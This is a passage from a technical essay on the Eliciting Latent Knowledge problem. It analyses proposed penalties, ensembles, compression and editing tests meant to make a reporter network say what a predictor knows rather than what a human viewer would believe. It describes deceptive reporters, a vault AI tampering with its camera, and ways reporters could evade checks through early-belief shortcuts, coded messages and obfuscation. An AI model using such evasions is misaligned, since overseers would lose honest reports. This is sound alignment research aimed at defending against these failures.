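An example with invented numbers shows how the penalty works. The predictor runs 100 steps, each taking 1 unit of computation, and the video is ready at step 100. By step 40, the predictor has computed what happens to the diamond. The direct translator needs 15 units to turn the state at step 40 into an answer. The human simulator needs only 10 to compute what a viewer would conclude from the finished video.

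| What the penalty covers | Direct translator | Human simulator | Training prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reporter's own computation | 15 | 10 | Human simulator |
| Reads | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| Both | 40 + 15 = 55 | 100 + 10 = 110 | Direct translator |

The zeros in the table arise because only reads are penalised. A reporter can then read just the predictor's inputs, which took no computation to produce, and repeat the predictor's work itself without penalty. Both reporters can do this, so the penalty no longer separates them. If the penalty also covers the reporter's own computation, repeating the work doesn't reduce the total. A direct translator that recomputes the first 40 steps gets a penalty of 40 for that computation instead of 40 for reading.

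The margin is fairly wide. The human simulator's total is 110, so the direct translator's total is lower as long as the predictor computes what happens to the diamond before step 95. Developers might also want to give the predictor's steps less weight, since the predictor has to run them anyway. The direct translator reads 60 fewer steps and does 5 more units of its own work, so its total is still lower if each step counts for more than a twelfth of a unit.

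Penalising reads also changes the result in the Game of Life illustration, where the plain time penalty selected the human simulator once objects became large enough. There, the direct translator took a trillion steps to match an object of a trillion cells, and human inference took a billion. Suppose that the predictor also spends one step on each of these cells in every generation, that its forecast covers 100 generations, and that the question is about generation 30. The penalty then counts 30 trillion steps of prediction and a trillion of matching for the direct translator, and 100 trillion steps of prediction and a billion of inference for the human simulator. Making the object larger no longer helps the human simulator, unless the question is about the very end of the forecast.

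Christiano and colleagues compare the scheme to attaching a head (a small network that answers questions) to every layer of the predictor and preferring the heads on earlier layers. In a standard network, each layer uses the output of the previous one, so a head on layer 40 depends on 40 layers of computation. Researchers can easily try this on language models because they can attach probes at any depth. The reporter could also choose the layer by adaptive computation time, in which a network learns when to stop computing on each input.

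The direct translator's penalty depends on whether the layer is the same for every input. Suppose that on a few training inputs the predictor computes the diamond's fate only at step 97. To get these inputs right, a single head must read step 97 on every input, which raises the direct translator's penalty to 112 on all inputs, 2 more than the human simulator's. If the reporter instead chooses where to stop on each input, the penalty is 112 only on those few. But such a reporter may also stop too early, and the main counterexample to this penalty depends on that.

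### Giving the reporter only inputs and noise

In their pseudocode, Christiano and colleagues get the same effect without tracking reads. They give the reporter only what the predictor starts from, and penalise the time the reporter takes. To use a later variable, the reporter has to compute it and everything leading up to it, so using later variables incurs a larger penalty.

The predictor starts from the first part of the video, the actions and some random numbers, which it needs because many futures are possible. It describes one possible world by a list of numbers, z, which another part of the model turns into the second part of the video. The predictor picks the numbers in z one at a time, and each pick depends on the earlier ones and on one random draw. The list of these draws is the noise, ε. The first part of the video, the actions and ε together determine z completely. We can think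 of ε as the results of all the coin tosses in that world, but not their consequences.

Developers choose the questions, score the answers and add the time to the loss just as they do under the plain time penalty. Between the question and the score, the procedure should be as follows:

1. Infer a z that fits the whole recording, and find the noise ε from which the predictor would have arrived at this z.
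2. Give the reporter the question, the first part of the video, the actions and ε, but not z or the second part of the video.
3. Let the reporter answer, and calculate how long it takes from these inputs.

The published pseudocode doesn't quite do this, because it gives the reporter ε when scoring the answer but z when measuring the time. Taken literally, the penalty would measure how quickly the reporter answers when it already has the finished description of the world. That is the plain time penalty, with no extra penalty for reading late variables. The accompanying text makes the intention clear, although it says "predictor" in one place where it must mean the reporter.

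Another problem is that the pseudocode takes ε from the random draws the model used when it inferred z from the whole recording. That inference relied on the second part of the video, which the reporter doesn't have, so the reporter can't use the same draws to rebuild z. In the extreme case where the recording leaves no doubt about what happened, every set of draws leads to the same z, so ε contains no information about z. Giving the reporter the second part of the video would not be a good solution, because the human simulator would then no longer have to compute it.

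Instead, developers can work backwards from z. For each number in z, they can calculate the draw that would have led the predictor to pick it, given only the first part of the video, the actions and the earlier numbers. These are the draws in step 1 of the list above, and the reporter can use them to rebuild z exactly.

This version is not fully equivalent to penalising reads, because the reporter can use a quicker method or a rougher model that is usually right instead of repeating the predictor's steps. This may help the direct translator, but it also helps the human simulator whenever a rough calculation is enough to tell what the video will show. The reporter also has to contain, or have access to, the predictor's rules for getting from ε to z, which could make it much larger than a network that reads finished activations.

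### When the viewer's belief comes first

Both versions penalise a pure human simulator heavily, but some other reporter may incur a smaller penalty than the direct translator. For instance, *Musings on the Speed Prior* points out that if the penalty on time is strong enough, training will favour a lookup table that stores the answers to all the training questions. In the example with 100 steps, a table that needs only the inputs and takes 5 units to search would incur a much smaller penalty than the direct translator's 55. Developers could rule out such tables by also penalising the reporter's complexity, but this would increase the direct translator's penalty too if the translation is long.

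Christiano and colleagues describe a bad reporter that is harder to rule out because it does more than memorise. If reading late variables carries a large penalty, a reporter does best to follow the predictor's computation from the beginning and stop once the penalty for reading further would outweigh the likely improvement in its answer. Along the way, it can search for arguments that already determine the answer, for example by running a faster, less accurate simulation of what comes next. Developers want it to stop only when it finds a good argument about where the diamond will be, but it can often stop sooner if it also accepts arguments about what the viewer will *believe*.

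In training, such arguments give the right answers because developers include only questions that people can answer confidently, and we assume that these answers are correct. If the reporter can show that a viewer will not become confident that the diamond is gone, then either the question is not in the training set or its label is "yes". The reporter can therefore say "yes" without finding out where the diamond is. For example, the camera's picture might freeze for a harmless reason while the diamond is in view, and no robber comes. The viewer doesn't notice the freeze and correctly says that the diamond is safe.

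We can add this shortcut to the invented example. On a share p of the training inputs, the predictor's state at step 25 already determines what the viewer will believe. Checking for this costs 2 on every input, and producing an answer costs 15 whether the reporter stops at step 25 or at step 40. The average cost of an answer is then

2 + p(25 + 15) + (1 − p)(40 + 15) = 57 − 15p

The direct translator uses 55 units, so the shortcut uses fewer on average when 15p > 2, or when p is above about 13%. If stopping early also saved the 15 units for producing the answer, the threshold would be about 7%.

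A larger predictor makes the shortcut more attractive. If each step takes 1,000 units of computation and the check still takes 2, the shortcut saves computation on average when it works on more than one training input in 7,500. Christiano and colleagues also argue, without giving numbers, that when inferring one more variable takes an extreme amount of computation, even a small chance of avoiding it justifies a long search for an argument. So the computational demand that rules out the pure human simulator also encourages this shortcut.

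Suppose a very competent robber enters the vault. He first rigs the camera so that it will always show the diamond in its place, and he makes sure that nothing else will ever reveal a theft. He will steal the diamond only if he can do so undetected. By step 25, the predictor has computed that he tampered with the camera, but not whether he will take the diamond. The viewer will not believe that the diamond is gone whatever he does next, so the reporter answers that it is safe and stops reading. At step 40, the predictor computes that he takes it. The direct translator reads that far and answers that the diamond is not safe.

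This reporter is still an improvement on the human simulator. If the robber steals the diamond first and fakes the picture afterwards, the reporter can detect the theft before anything determines the viewer's belief, and answer correctly. It fails when the tampering comes first. This situation may not be rare, because the vault's AI searches for plans that get good reports. Christiano and colleagues note that the vault itself might tamper in this way, since no other kind of tampering would make the reporter say that the diamond is safe.

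Could better data remove the shortcut? Operators who try to fool the viewers could stage such thefts and label them correctly. Let q be the share of such recordings in the training set, let p include them, and let each wrong answer cost 1. The shortcut adds q to the answer loss but saves λ(15p − 2) in the penalty, so training prefers the direct translator when

q > λ(15p − 2)

With p at 20% and λ at 0.01, more than 1% of the data would have to be staged tampering. A larger λ would require even more, because it gives more weight to the time the shortcut saves. Even with enough staged recordings, the reporter could check only for the kinds of tampering that human operators think of, and use the shortcut otherwise.

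### Imitative generalisation

The reporter with the shortcut still translates directly whenever the shortcut doesn't apply. If it simulated a human in those cases instead, its penalty would be 110 rather than 55 on a fraction 1 − p of the inputs, which would raise its average penalty by 55(1 − p). So this reporter contains a direct translator that developers could try to extract.

If developers knew the shortcut in advance, they could build it into the reporter by hand and train only the rest. In the example, the direct translator handles the remaining inputs with a lower penalty, so training would select it. The developers would then remove the shortcut to get honest answers. But they generally can't know which shortcuts will help, because this depends on the details of the predictor, the people and the data. Christiano and colleagues would therefore give the reporter's task to people with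 AI assistants and let training find the information that helps them, a method called imitative generalisation.

Christiano proposed imitative generalisation before the work on ELK. Developers search not for a network that gives the right answers but for background information, Z, that helps *people* give them. The essay *notes on learning the prior* expresses the aim as finding the Z with the highest value of

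Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, Z) + log P(Z)

Here each xᵢ is a training case and yᵢ is its correct answer. P(yᵢ | xᵢ, Z) is the probability a person relying on Z would assign to that answer, and P(Z) is how plausible the person finds Z before seeing the data. So a good Z has to fit the data and make sense to people. Asking people about every possible Z would take far too long, so developers train models to predict people's judgments.

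The essay refers to an example by Beth Barnes in which the task is to identify dog breeds from photographs. Z could be a guide to what the breeds look like. Once the search has found a good guide, people use it to label a random sample of the new photographs, and a network learns to imitate them on the rest. The network only has to imitate people on photographs of the same kind as those they labelled. People, using the guide, handle the harder step of generalising from the old photographs to the new ones.

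When people do the reporter's task, one page of Z might list the activations that show where the diamond is, and another might contain an instruction to stop once they are sure what the viewer will believe. To answer honestly, they would use only the page about the diamond.

But that page might be headed "diamond present" and actually describe the activations that show whether a viewer will *see* a diamond. People who rely on it would give correct answers in training, but when asked for the truth, they would report the viewer's belief without realising it. Christiano and colleagues discuss a similar problem with imitative generalisation as a way to get better labels: the model of the world that predicts best might discard familiar concepts such as "diamond", or keep their names and change their meaning. Penalising reads makes the misleading page less attractive when the information about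 the video comes late, but in the competent robber case it comes early. Developers would then have to rely on people to notice that the page is implausible, which P(Z) is meant to capture.

It may be very hard to judge P(Z) if Z is large, because people have to assess Z as a whole but can understand only a small part of it at a time. *notes on learning the prior* gives a more optimistic account of using Z, since a person who wants to answer one question needs only the relevant pages, and an AI model could find them. The essay also reports the view of Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, that Z is likely to end up as the weights of a neural network. People would then need tools to interpret it. Irving adds in a comment that such tools have to simplify statistical information before people can understand it. He thinks safety requires either that the simplified version is close enough to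 what the model knows or that "something like ELK works". If he is right, extracting a direct translator in this way might first require a solution to ELK.

Even a page that describes the right activations may be unreliable in the cases that matter most. During training, people use the shortcut whenever the viewer's belief comes first, so training doesn't test the translation on those inputs, which include the competent robber's theft. The translation may well be correct there too, but its success on other inputs is only weak evidence of that. Including it may also gain little. If the shortcut works on 99% of the training inputs, direct translation saves only 0.55 units per question over simulating a human on the rest, so even a small penalty on the length of Z could exclude it.

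### Ensembles of reporters

If Christiano and colleagues had to use a powerful AI soon, they would train many reporters and reject a plan when any one of them mentioned tampering. The reporters would differ in their data, network architectures, training algorithms and penalties. Some would work from inputs and noise, as described above. Others would be trained with penalties on time, on complexity and on working equally well with many different predictors.

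If one reporter raises an alarm that no human viewer would have raised, it should outweigh all the others. A reporter that does well in training but fails elsewhere is probably doing something like simulating a human, and a human would not have noticed the tampering. The reporter that raises the alarm is therefore more likely than the others to be reporting information inside the predictor. This stops being true if developers reward reporters for alarming answers or for disagreeing with one another, because the reporters may then raise alarms for no good reason.

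Some contest entrants suggested the opposite, selecting reporters that agree with the rest. The Alignment Research Center replied that this can help only if the ensemble already contains direct translators. Even then, if training tends to produce certain human simulators, a rule that rewards agreement will favour them more. The Center also thought that getting even one direct translator into the ensemble would achieve most of the ensemble's purpose.

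An ensemble helps most if its members fail on different inputs. Suppose each of ten reporters detects a certain kind of tampering 30% of the time. If they fail independently, at least one of them detects it about 97% of the time, but if they all fail on the same inputs, the ensemble detects it only 30% of the time. In the example with 100 steps, a penalty on the reporter's time alone selects the human simulator, and a penalty that also covers reads selects the reporter with the shortcut when p is high enough. Neither of them reports the competent robber's theft. With perfect labels, training more reporters with different values of λ would not help either, because the shortcut is the better strategy for all of them whenever 15p > 2. The developers would need to train a reporter in a way that makes the shortcut a bad strategy, perhaps by including many more staged thefts in its data.

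False alarms limit how many reporters an ensemble can usefully contain. If each reporter wrongly rejects 1% of harmless plans and these errors are independent, an ensemble of ten rejects nearly 10% of harmless plans and an ensemble of a hundred rejects 63%. Developers might then be tempted to remove the reporters that raise the most alarms, and one of these could be the direct translator.

The vault's AI also chooses among many plans and keeps only those that no reporter rejects. Even if the ensemble detects 97% of dangerous plans, the search may find the other 3%, especially if those plans produce the best-looking videos. The detection rate on typical plans can therefore be much higher than the rate on the plans the vault would carry out.

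Christiano and colleagues think that an ensemble could plausibly work in straightforward cases but would almost certainly fail for large predictors that learn or plan while making a forecast. A predictor might build a new model of the robber from the first part of each video. Some of its knowledge would then be in this inner model, and the reporter would have to work out how to translate that model each time. Christiano and colleagues don't find it particularly plausible that the penalty on late variables would also lead the reporter to choose an honest translator for the inner model. Finding the translator takes so much more computation than using it to answer a question that the time saved by reading early variables of the inner model would make little difference to the total penalty.

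## Limiting or compressing what the reporter may read

With a penalty on reads, the reporter may read anything in the predictor, but the penalty is larger for variables that took more computation to produce. Developers could instead limit how much the reporter can read, or remove the information that would reveal what a viewer will believe. ARC received several proposals of this kind in its 2022 contest.

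### The prize contest

ARC held the contest mostly to find researchers it might hire, according to Holden Karnofsky's *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* (2022). The organisation was about a year old and consisted of Paul Christiano and Mark Xu. Karnofsky, who sat on its board, entered the contest and urged others to do the same, though he expected most of them to spend more than half their time trying to understand the rules.

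ARC received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. A prize meant that ARC needed a new counterexample to defeat the proposal, and ARC's summary of the results includes a counterexample to every family of winning proposals.

Six winners proposed penalising a reporter that depends on too many parts of the predictor, and two winning entries proposed compressing the predictor's state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* lists $10,000 for a proposal by Jacob Hilton, one of the six, and $10,000 for proposals by "P", an anonymous entrant who also appears in the compression family. Karnofsky, another of the six, was ineligible for a $15,000 award because of his seat on the board. ARC published summaries of the families and let entrants choose whether to post their own entries.

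### Counting variables

The simplest restriction penalizes the reporter for each of the predictor's variables it reads. To let gradient descent reduce this penalty, developers could multiply each activation by a gate between 0 and 1 before it reaches the reporter, and use the sum of the gates as the penalty. Training would then close every gate that doesn't improve the answers enough to outweigh what it adds to the penalty.

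The hope is that the truth about the diamond is stored in a few variables while the evidence a viewer would use is spread over the whole video. Suppose that a robber who steals the diamond always leaves a trace in one of three frames, each equally likely, and that half of the training inputs contain a theft. The predictor has one variable for whether the diamond is in its place and one for each frame. The direct translator reads one variable. The human simulator reads 2.5 on average, even when it stops at the first frame with a trace.

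However, a count does not measure how much computation produced each variable, so the human simulator's penalty depends only on the size of the video. The nine features ARC listed before the contest allow for the earlier case in which direct translation involves ten billion of the predictor's nodes. A video of 1,000 frames with a million pixels each has only one billion values, so the human simulator receives the smaller penalty.

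Karnofsky raised a general form of this worry in a comment on ARC's report. He suggested that if the predictor's concepts are foreign enough to ours, predicting what a person will say may be easier than translating, and penalties on complexity, time and late variables would then probably make things worse. ARC replied that this is plausible for complexity, somewhat less so for time, and not very plausible for a good version of the penalty on late variables. It is hard to see how translating the predictor's results could come later than using them to produce a video and then interpreting that video. I think this is a decent argument, but it depends on the order of these steps, which a penalty based on a count ignores.

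Counting the variables the reporter reads also fails when the direct translator needs few of them, if the reporter may choose what to read on each input. On some inputs, the reporter can work out what the viewer will believe from fewer activations than it needs to work out what is true. ARC considers this almost exactly the same as the early-belief counterexample to the penalty on late variables, so the breaker needs no further assumption about the world.

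Some entrants proposed changing the reporter's architecture so that it has to do most of its computation after seeing only a small portion of the predictor's activations. This would hinder a human simulator that needs the whole video before it can begin its inference, but it would hinder a reporter much less if it has found a small portion of the activations from which the viewer's belief already follows.

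### A reconstructor as the second player

Counting variables treats them all alike, although some reveal far more about the video than others. Several entrants therefore proposed training a second model, the reconstructor, to predict parts of the observations from the same activations the reporter reads. They would penalize the reporter when the reconstructor succeeds.

Let h stand for the predictor's activations, A for the ones the reporter reads to answer question q, and h_A for their values. The predicted video is v and the human label is y. With R for the reporter and G for the reconstructor, we can write the training objective as

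min over R and A, max over G: average of [ answer loss(R(q, h_A), y) + λ × success(G(h_A), v) ]

Developers alternate between training the reconstructor to recover more of the video from what the reporter has read and training the reporter to answer well while reading activations that help the reconstructor less. If the reporter chooses different activations on different inputs, the reconstructor must also see which ones it chose, because the choice itself can reveal information about the video.

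One way to measure the reconstructor's success is to have it assign a probability to each possible video. We divide the probability it gave the actual video by that video's overall frequency, and its score is the base-2 logarithm of the result. The best possible reconstructor's average score is then the mutual information between the activations and the video, which is the number of bits of information the activations carry about the video. This is above zero for any reporter that answers the training questions correctly, including the direct translator, because people can work out the right answers from the video.

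In the example with three frames, we can use a cruder measure, the share of videos the reconstructor guesses exactly. There are four possible videos. One has no trace and makes up half of the training inputs, and the other three each have the trace in a different position and make up a sixth each. If the reporter reads only the variable for the diamond, the reconstructor is always right when the diamond is safe and right a third of the time when it is gone, so it is right two thirds of the time overall. If the reporter reads the frames, the reconstructor is always right.

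| What the reporter reads | Wrong answers in training | Videos guessed | Total loss with λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (always answers "safe") | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.65 |
| The diamond variable | 0 | 2/3 | 0.20 |
| All three frames | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

Training selects the direct translator here, as it would for any positive λ below 3. Above 3, it selects a reporter that reads nothing.

Now suppose the predictor has no separate variable for the diamond. Instead, it has one for the robber's route, with the values "no robber", "route 1", "route 2" and "route 3". Any robber takes the diamond, and his route determines which frame the trace will appear in. As a step in predicting the video, the predictor also computes whether any trace will be visible. In the training data, a trace is visible exactly when the diamond is gone.

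| What the reporter reads | Wrong answers in training | Videos guessed | Total loss with λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robber's route | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Whether a trace will be visible | 0 | 2/3 | 0.20 |
| All three frames | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

The direct translator has to read the route, and the whole video can be predicted from the route. A reporter that reads only whether a trace will be visible gets a smaller penalty for every positive λ. When a robber takes the diamond by route 2 and wipes away his trace, this reporter reports that the diamond is safe, as a person watching the video would. The penalty makes the outcome worse, because without it the two reporters would tie, since each reads one variable and makes no mistakes in training.

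In ARC's general version of this counterexample, a set of activations that determines the human's belief may sometimes have a lower penalty than any set that determines the truth. This differs technically from the early-belief counterexample because it concerns what the activations reveal, rather than their number or how early they come. But the two have the same structure, and ARC was unsure whether a proposal that needed only this change to the counterexample deserved a prize. Most of the proposals had other components that required a more complex counterexample to defeat.

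The reconstructor needs a limit on its computation, but there is no obvious way to set it. If the reconstructor is too weak, the reporter can read activations that determine the video in some complicated way and incur hardly any penalty. If it is strong enough to finish the predictor's computation, it can recover the video from any early state that determines the outcome. A direct translator that reads such a state then incurs the same penalty as the human simulator, so the penalty no longer distinguishes early variables from late ones.

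Developers must also decide which observations the reconstructor should recover. Friedl and colleagues describe a drone that sends a person both its camera feed and its LiDAR data, which are distances measured by laser. The person can see the LiDAR data but can't interpret them. Suppose the reconstructor had to recover both feeds. A direct translator that reads the shapes of nearby objects would help it recover the LiDAR data, while a human simulator that uses only the camera feed might not. The penalty would then partly fall on the direct translator, which is the honest reporter. It would be better for the reconstructor to recover only the observations that people rely on.

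Other entrants proposed training an auxiliary model to predict human behaviour from the reporter's activations and penalising the reporter if this worked, because a human simulator must contain a model of people. ARC gave these proposals only honourable mentions, since a human simulator can scramble its computation so that it is useless for any other purpose. In the extreme case, it could use indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic technique for hiding how a program works without changing what it does. The reconstructor is less vulnerable to this because it uses the predictor's activations, which the reporter can choose among but can't rewrite.

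### A fixed set for each question

If the problem is that the reporter can choose which activations to read based on the input, developers could instead give it a small set of activations for each question and use the same set on every input. A reporter that relies on the truth on some inputs and on the viewer's belief on others would then need both kinds of activation in that set, so switching between them would not reduce the number it needs.

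Limiting what the reporter may read could work well in the Game of Life. To answer whether an object is at a certain place at step 30, the direct translator needs only a small neighbourhood of cells at about that step, whereas the human simulator needs counts from many blocks and many later steps.

ARC's counterexample is a predictor in which facts have no fixed location. Suppose it keeps a list of claims about the world, written in an internal language, and adds each claim as it infers it. The claim that the robber has the diamond might be on line 12 for one input and line 4,017 for another, depending on what the predictor inferred first. If the claim is equally likely to be on any of 10,000 lines, a fixed set of 100 lines contains it 1% of the time, so an honest reporter limited to that set can rarely answer whether the robber has the diamond.

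The predicted video, however, is always in the same place, because developers trained the predictor to put it there. So requiring the reporter to always read the same set of locations can restrict the human simulator less than the direct translator, unless the set is too small to include the useful parts of the video or developers explicitly exclude those parts.

Scattered storage was not among the nine features ARC listed, so the breaker has to add it to the story. This seems a small addition, because a person's notes on a complicated event are rarely in the same order twice, and there is no particular reason a predictor's should be. ARC concludes that developers would have to let the reporter choose what to read, which brings back the early-belief problem.

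The same difficulty affects a prize-winning proposal by Abram Demski. Developers take an example and choose a hypothetical answer to one question, such as "the camera is broken". They make the smallest change to the predictor's state that causes the reporter to give this answer, recompute everything downstream, and have a person judge whether the reporter's other answers are still plausible. This change is much easier to make correctly if each answer depends on a fixed set of variables.

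Without fixed locations, a bad reporter can treat one part of the predictor's state as a signal. While the signal looks normal, the reporter simulates a human. When someone alters the signal, the reporter interprets the alteration as a coded description of the hypothetical case and simulates a human answering questions about that case. Altering the signal takes a much smaller change than altering what the predictor has computed about the camera, so the search for the smallest change will alter the signal instead. The resulting answers will all seem plausible but have nothing to do with what would happen if the camera broke.

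### Random subsets for many reporters

Developers who don't know where the relevant facts are in the predictor could train many reporters, each with access to a different random subset of the predictor's activations. Reporters that can neither translate nor simulate would do badly in training, and the developers would discard them. The developers would hope that some of the remaining reporters have the information they need to translate but not to simulate.

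Whether this works depends on how many activations each method needs. Suppose each subset includes every activation independently with probability r. Translation requires a particular group of a activations and simulation requires a separate group of b. A share δ = rᵃ of the subsets then allows translation. Among these, the share that also allows simulation is

rᵇ = δ^(b/a)

If translation needs 10 activations, simulation needs 10,000, and each activation has a probability r of one half of being readable, then one subset in 1,024 allows translation and practically none allows simulation. An ensemble of 5,000 reporters would contain about five direct translators and no human simulators.

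If translation instead needs 10,000 activations and simulation needs 10, r must be about 0.9993 for even one subset in a thousand to allow translation. At that value, 99.3% of the subsets that allow translation also allow simulation, so the developers again have two reporters that fit the data equally well. ARC's counterexample is that if human simulators depend on far fewer activations than direct translators, nearly every subset large enough for honesty may also be large enough for simulation. This requires little beyond the features already on ARC's list, since the predictor can grow without limit while the video and the human model stay the same size.

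Developers could also drop activations in groups rather than independently, for instance by removing all the late layers at once. ARC thinks that such patterns might do somewhat better quantitatively, but that they still make the reporter depend on fewer or different activations and are open to the same counterexamples. For example, removing the late layers leaves in place any early variable that determines what the viewer believes.

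A few entrants also proposed hiding random parts of the input. Because any clue in the video might be hidden, the human simulator has to guess whether the person who wrote the label saw it. ARC replied that a modified human simulator could give the best answer under this uncertainty, and could also use the fact that people were confident about every question in the training set. Partly hidden observations make inference harder for any predictor that works with them, not only the human simulator.

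### Compressing the predictor's state

All of these methods give the reporter some of the predictor's activations unchanged. Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer won a prize for proposing compression instead, as did P. In these proposals, another model, the compressor, reads the predictor's whole state and writes a summary, Z. The reporter sees only Z and must use it to answer a large set of questions, S. This handles scattered storage, because the compressor can look for each fact wherever it is stored.

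Developers can penalise Z for its length. They can also train a reconstructor to recover the video from Z and penalise its success. This second objective is the same as before, with Z replacing h_A and the compressor replacing the choice of activations. Developers hope that either penalty will make Z keep what the reporter needs to answer honestly and lose the details needed to work out what a viewer would believe. A reporter that is unsure what the viewer saw would struggle to give the viewer's belief instead of the truth.

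But the compressor sees everything, including the video, and it can do the human simulation itself. ARC's counterexample works as follows:

1. The compressor simulates a person who has watched the video and works out how probable that person would consider each possible world.
2. It groups together worlds that give the same answers to all the questions in S.
3. It encodes the result as efficiently as information theory allows, with short codes for groups that the person finds likely.

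The resulting Z answers every question in S and reveals nothing about the video beyond what those answers imply. It also reproduces all the human simulator's mistakes. ARC points out that this Z is substantially shorter than one that leaves the translation to the reporter, because it can omit everything in the predictor's state that means nothing to people.

An honest compressor could do the translation itself and write down only the true answers. If S contains 20 yes-or-no questions, 20 bits are enough for the true answers, and also for the answers a viewer would give. The two lists are identical in training, where people answer correctly, so neither the length of Z nor the reconstructor's success can distinguish these two compressors. The choice between direct translation and human simulation has moved from the reporter to the compressor, and the penalty on Z doesn't affect it.

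The work of producing Z might still separate direct translation from human imitation, and ARC is less sure of its counterexample on this point. The most naive compressor would go through every possible world. Twenty yes-or-no questions have about a million combinations of answers, which a computer can handle, but 300 have more combinations than there are atoms in the observable universe. The compressor would therefore need a shortcut. For example, if a person considered the 300 answers independent, it could encode each one separately. ARC says that such shortcuts exist in some settings, but counts their availability as a further pessimistic assumption. Among the proposals to restrict access, this is the clearest case in which the breaker needs a new assumption of that kind. In practice, ARC expects the best compressor to use something like direct translation in some places and something more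 like human imitation in others.

Compression with a reconstructor also lacks an advantage of selection. The reporter cannot rewrite the predictor's activations, but developers train the compressor and the reporter together, so the two could develop a code that the reconstructor hasn't learned to decode. Z might then contain most of the video in scrambled form. Strictly limiting Z's length would reduce this risk, as would periodically training a new reconstructor.

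Another prize-winning entry uses a bottleneck for nearly the opposite purpose. In *ELK contest submission*, written with Victoria Krakovna, Varma and Kumar split the model into a reporter and a predictor that has to rely on the reporter's output. Here a good summary *helps* to predict the observations. They argue that a human simulator would lose more of the model's information about the world than a direct translator would, so the predictor would do worse. They assume that direct translation preserves everything in the model's picture of the world that human concepts can express.

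ARC placed this entry among those that reward a reporter for being useful to another AI. Even if developers strip out differences in wording and demand consistent answers, such a reporter could still hide coded information in details that no observation settles, such as ARC's extreme example of what is happening on the dark side of the moon. Developers can leave out questions that plainly have nothing to do with the vault, but they can't reasonably omit whether someone has tampered with the camera, and the observations don't settle that either when tampering is plausible. ARC treats the existence of such an efficient code as a substantive extra assumption too, which is why these entries won prizes.

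## Detecting answers that depend only on predicted observations

Developers could let a reporter read everything and test what its answers depend on, instead of restricting what it reads. If the predictor's conclusion about the diamond changes but the video stays the same, the direct translator changes its answer and the human simulator doesn't. Several contest entries tried to base a penalty on this difference.

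### Comparing gradients

One entry, which received an honourable mention, compares two gradients. A gradient lists how much a quantity would change if each number it depends on increased slightly. Developers calculate how the reporter's answer and the predicted video would each change with the numbers in the predictor's state. They then remove the part of the answer's gradient that acts through the video, and penalise the reporter if little is left.

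Let Jₐ be the matrix of gradients for the answer and Jᵥ the matrix of gradients for the video. P is a projection that keeps only those small changes to the state that leave the video as it is. The penalty is

‖Jₐ‖ / ‖JₐP‖

where ‖ ‖ measures the overall size of a matrix. A human simulator's answer is a function of the video, so by the chain rule Jₐ is some matrix times Jᵥ. Since JᵥP is zero, JₐP is zero too, and the penalty is infinite. The smallest possible penalty is 1, for an answer whose gradient has nothing in common with the video's.

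Suppose the state consists of three numbers: d measures the predictor's evidence that the diamond is in its place, t measures how far a robber has rigged the camera to show a diamond, and u is the temperature inside a wall, which no camera shows. The diamond appears in the video with brightness d + t, so the video's gradient is (1, 1, 0). A human simulator that answers d + t has the same gradient, so the projection leaves zero. The direct translator answers d, with gradient (1, 0, 0), and the projection leaves (½, −½, 0). Moving the state in this direction raises d and lowers t by equal amounts, so the video stays the same. The direct translator's penalty is about 1.41.

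The Alignment Research Center grouped this entry with others that a reporter can defeat by picking a world that fits the video, using the predictor's state as a random seed. The entrants objected that their penalty applies to the reporter's whole distribution over answers, so picking randomly from that distribution does not change the penalty. If a reporter distorted the distribution itself, its answers would start to differ from the labels.

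But a gradient measures how steeply an answer changes, not how far. The human simulator could add a zigzag that depends on the wall temperature u, with a slope of 10 everywhere, but never moves the answer by more than 0.001. This would barely affect how well it fits the labels, but its penalty would fall from infinity to 1.01, below the direct translator's. The direct translator can add a zigzag too, and if the zigzags are steep enough, both penalties are practically 1. Measuring larger changes instead of slopes would expose the zigzag. However, the reporter could then limit its random variation to questions that people can't answer confidently, which have no labels for it to get wrong.

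The test also needs some changes to the state that leave the video unchanged. In a large predictor, almost every variable may slightly affect some pixel. If these effects are all different, P removes everything and the direct translator gets an infinite penalty as well. Developers would have to choose a threshold and ignore effects weaker than it.

The entrants gave a counterexample of their own. A sophisticated predictor may contain a model of people that predicts what someone would think on seeing any given video. A reporter could run this model on the predicted video and repeat its conclusion. Its answers would then vary with the predictor's information about the viewer, such as how attentive he is. The video doesn't reveal this information, so some of the gradient remains after the projection, even though the reporter still only gives the viewer's opinion.

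### Editing the predictor's state

Abram Demski proposes making large changes to the state on purpose. Developers look for the smallest edit that makes the reporter give a chosen answer, and a person then judges its other answers. In the most demanding version, they start from an example in which the diamond plainly stays in the vault, and the edit has to make the reporter say that the diamond is gone while the predicted video still shows it. Before asking further questions, developers reset the reporter so it has no memory of the search, and present the edited state as if it were real.

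The person who ordered the edit knows that the diamond is gone, but a simulated viewer doesn't, because the video looks normal. Human operators who stage tampering also know what the video doesn't show, but they can only stage tampering that they understand. Edits don't have this limit because nobody has to carry out the theft.

A pure human simulator fails this test because its answer is a function of the video, so no edit that preserves the video can change the answer. If developers allow the video to change, the smallest edit that changes the simulator's answer may affect only the picture. Suppose the predictor draws each frame from the diamond's position, and the edit erases the diamond from frame 10 without changing the position. The diamond reappears in frame 11, and a person will find any explanation of this implausible. But if the edited video convincingly shows an empty pedestal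 throughout, simulating the viewer gives the right answers and the test does not detect the simulator.

Demski derived this test from the philosopher Robert Nozick's account of knowledge, which says that someone knows a fact if they would believe it if it were true and would not believe it if it were false. Demski applies a similar standard to translation. If a translation is good, a hypothetical change in the predictor's picture of the world has the same consequences as the corresponding change in the human's picture.

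ARC's counterexample was a reporter that reads a small edit as a coded message about the hypothetical case. Such an edit needs only about ten bits to identify which of 1,000 hypothetical cases applies. An honest edit can be much larger. If the predictor has a node for every point in space, an honest edit must change the node at every point the diamond occupies. Resetting the reporter doesn't help, because the message is in the predictor.

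Demski suggested penalising reporters that always look for messages in the same place, but a reporter could spread its messages over many places. Developers could also edit only the inputs, such as the first part of the video, so that the predictor is only ever in states it could really reach. But a few altered pixels can also carry a message, and producing the hypothetical case may take much larger changes to the inputs.

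### Working with too many predictors

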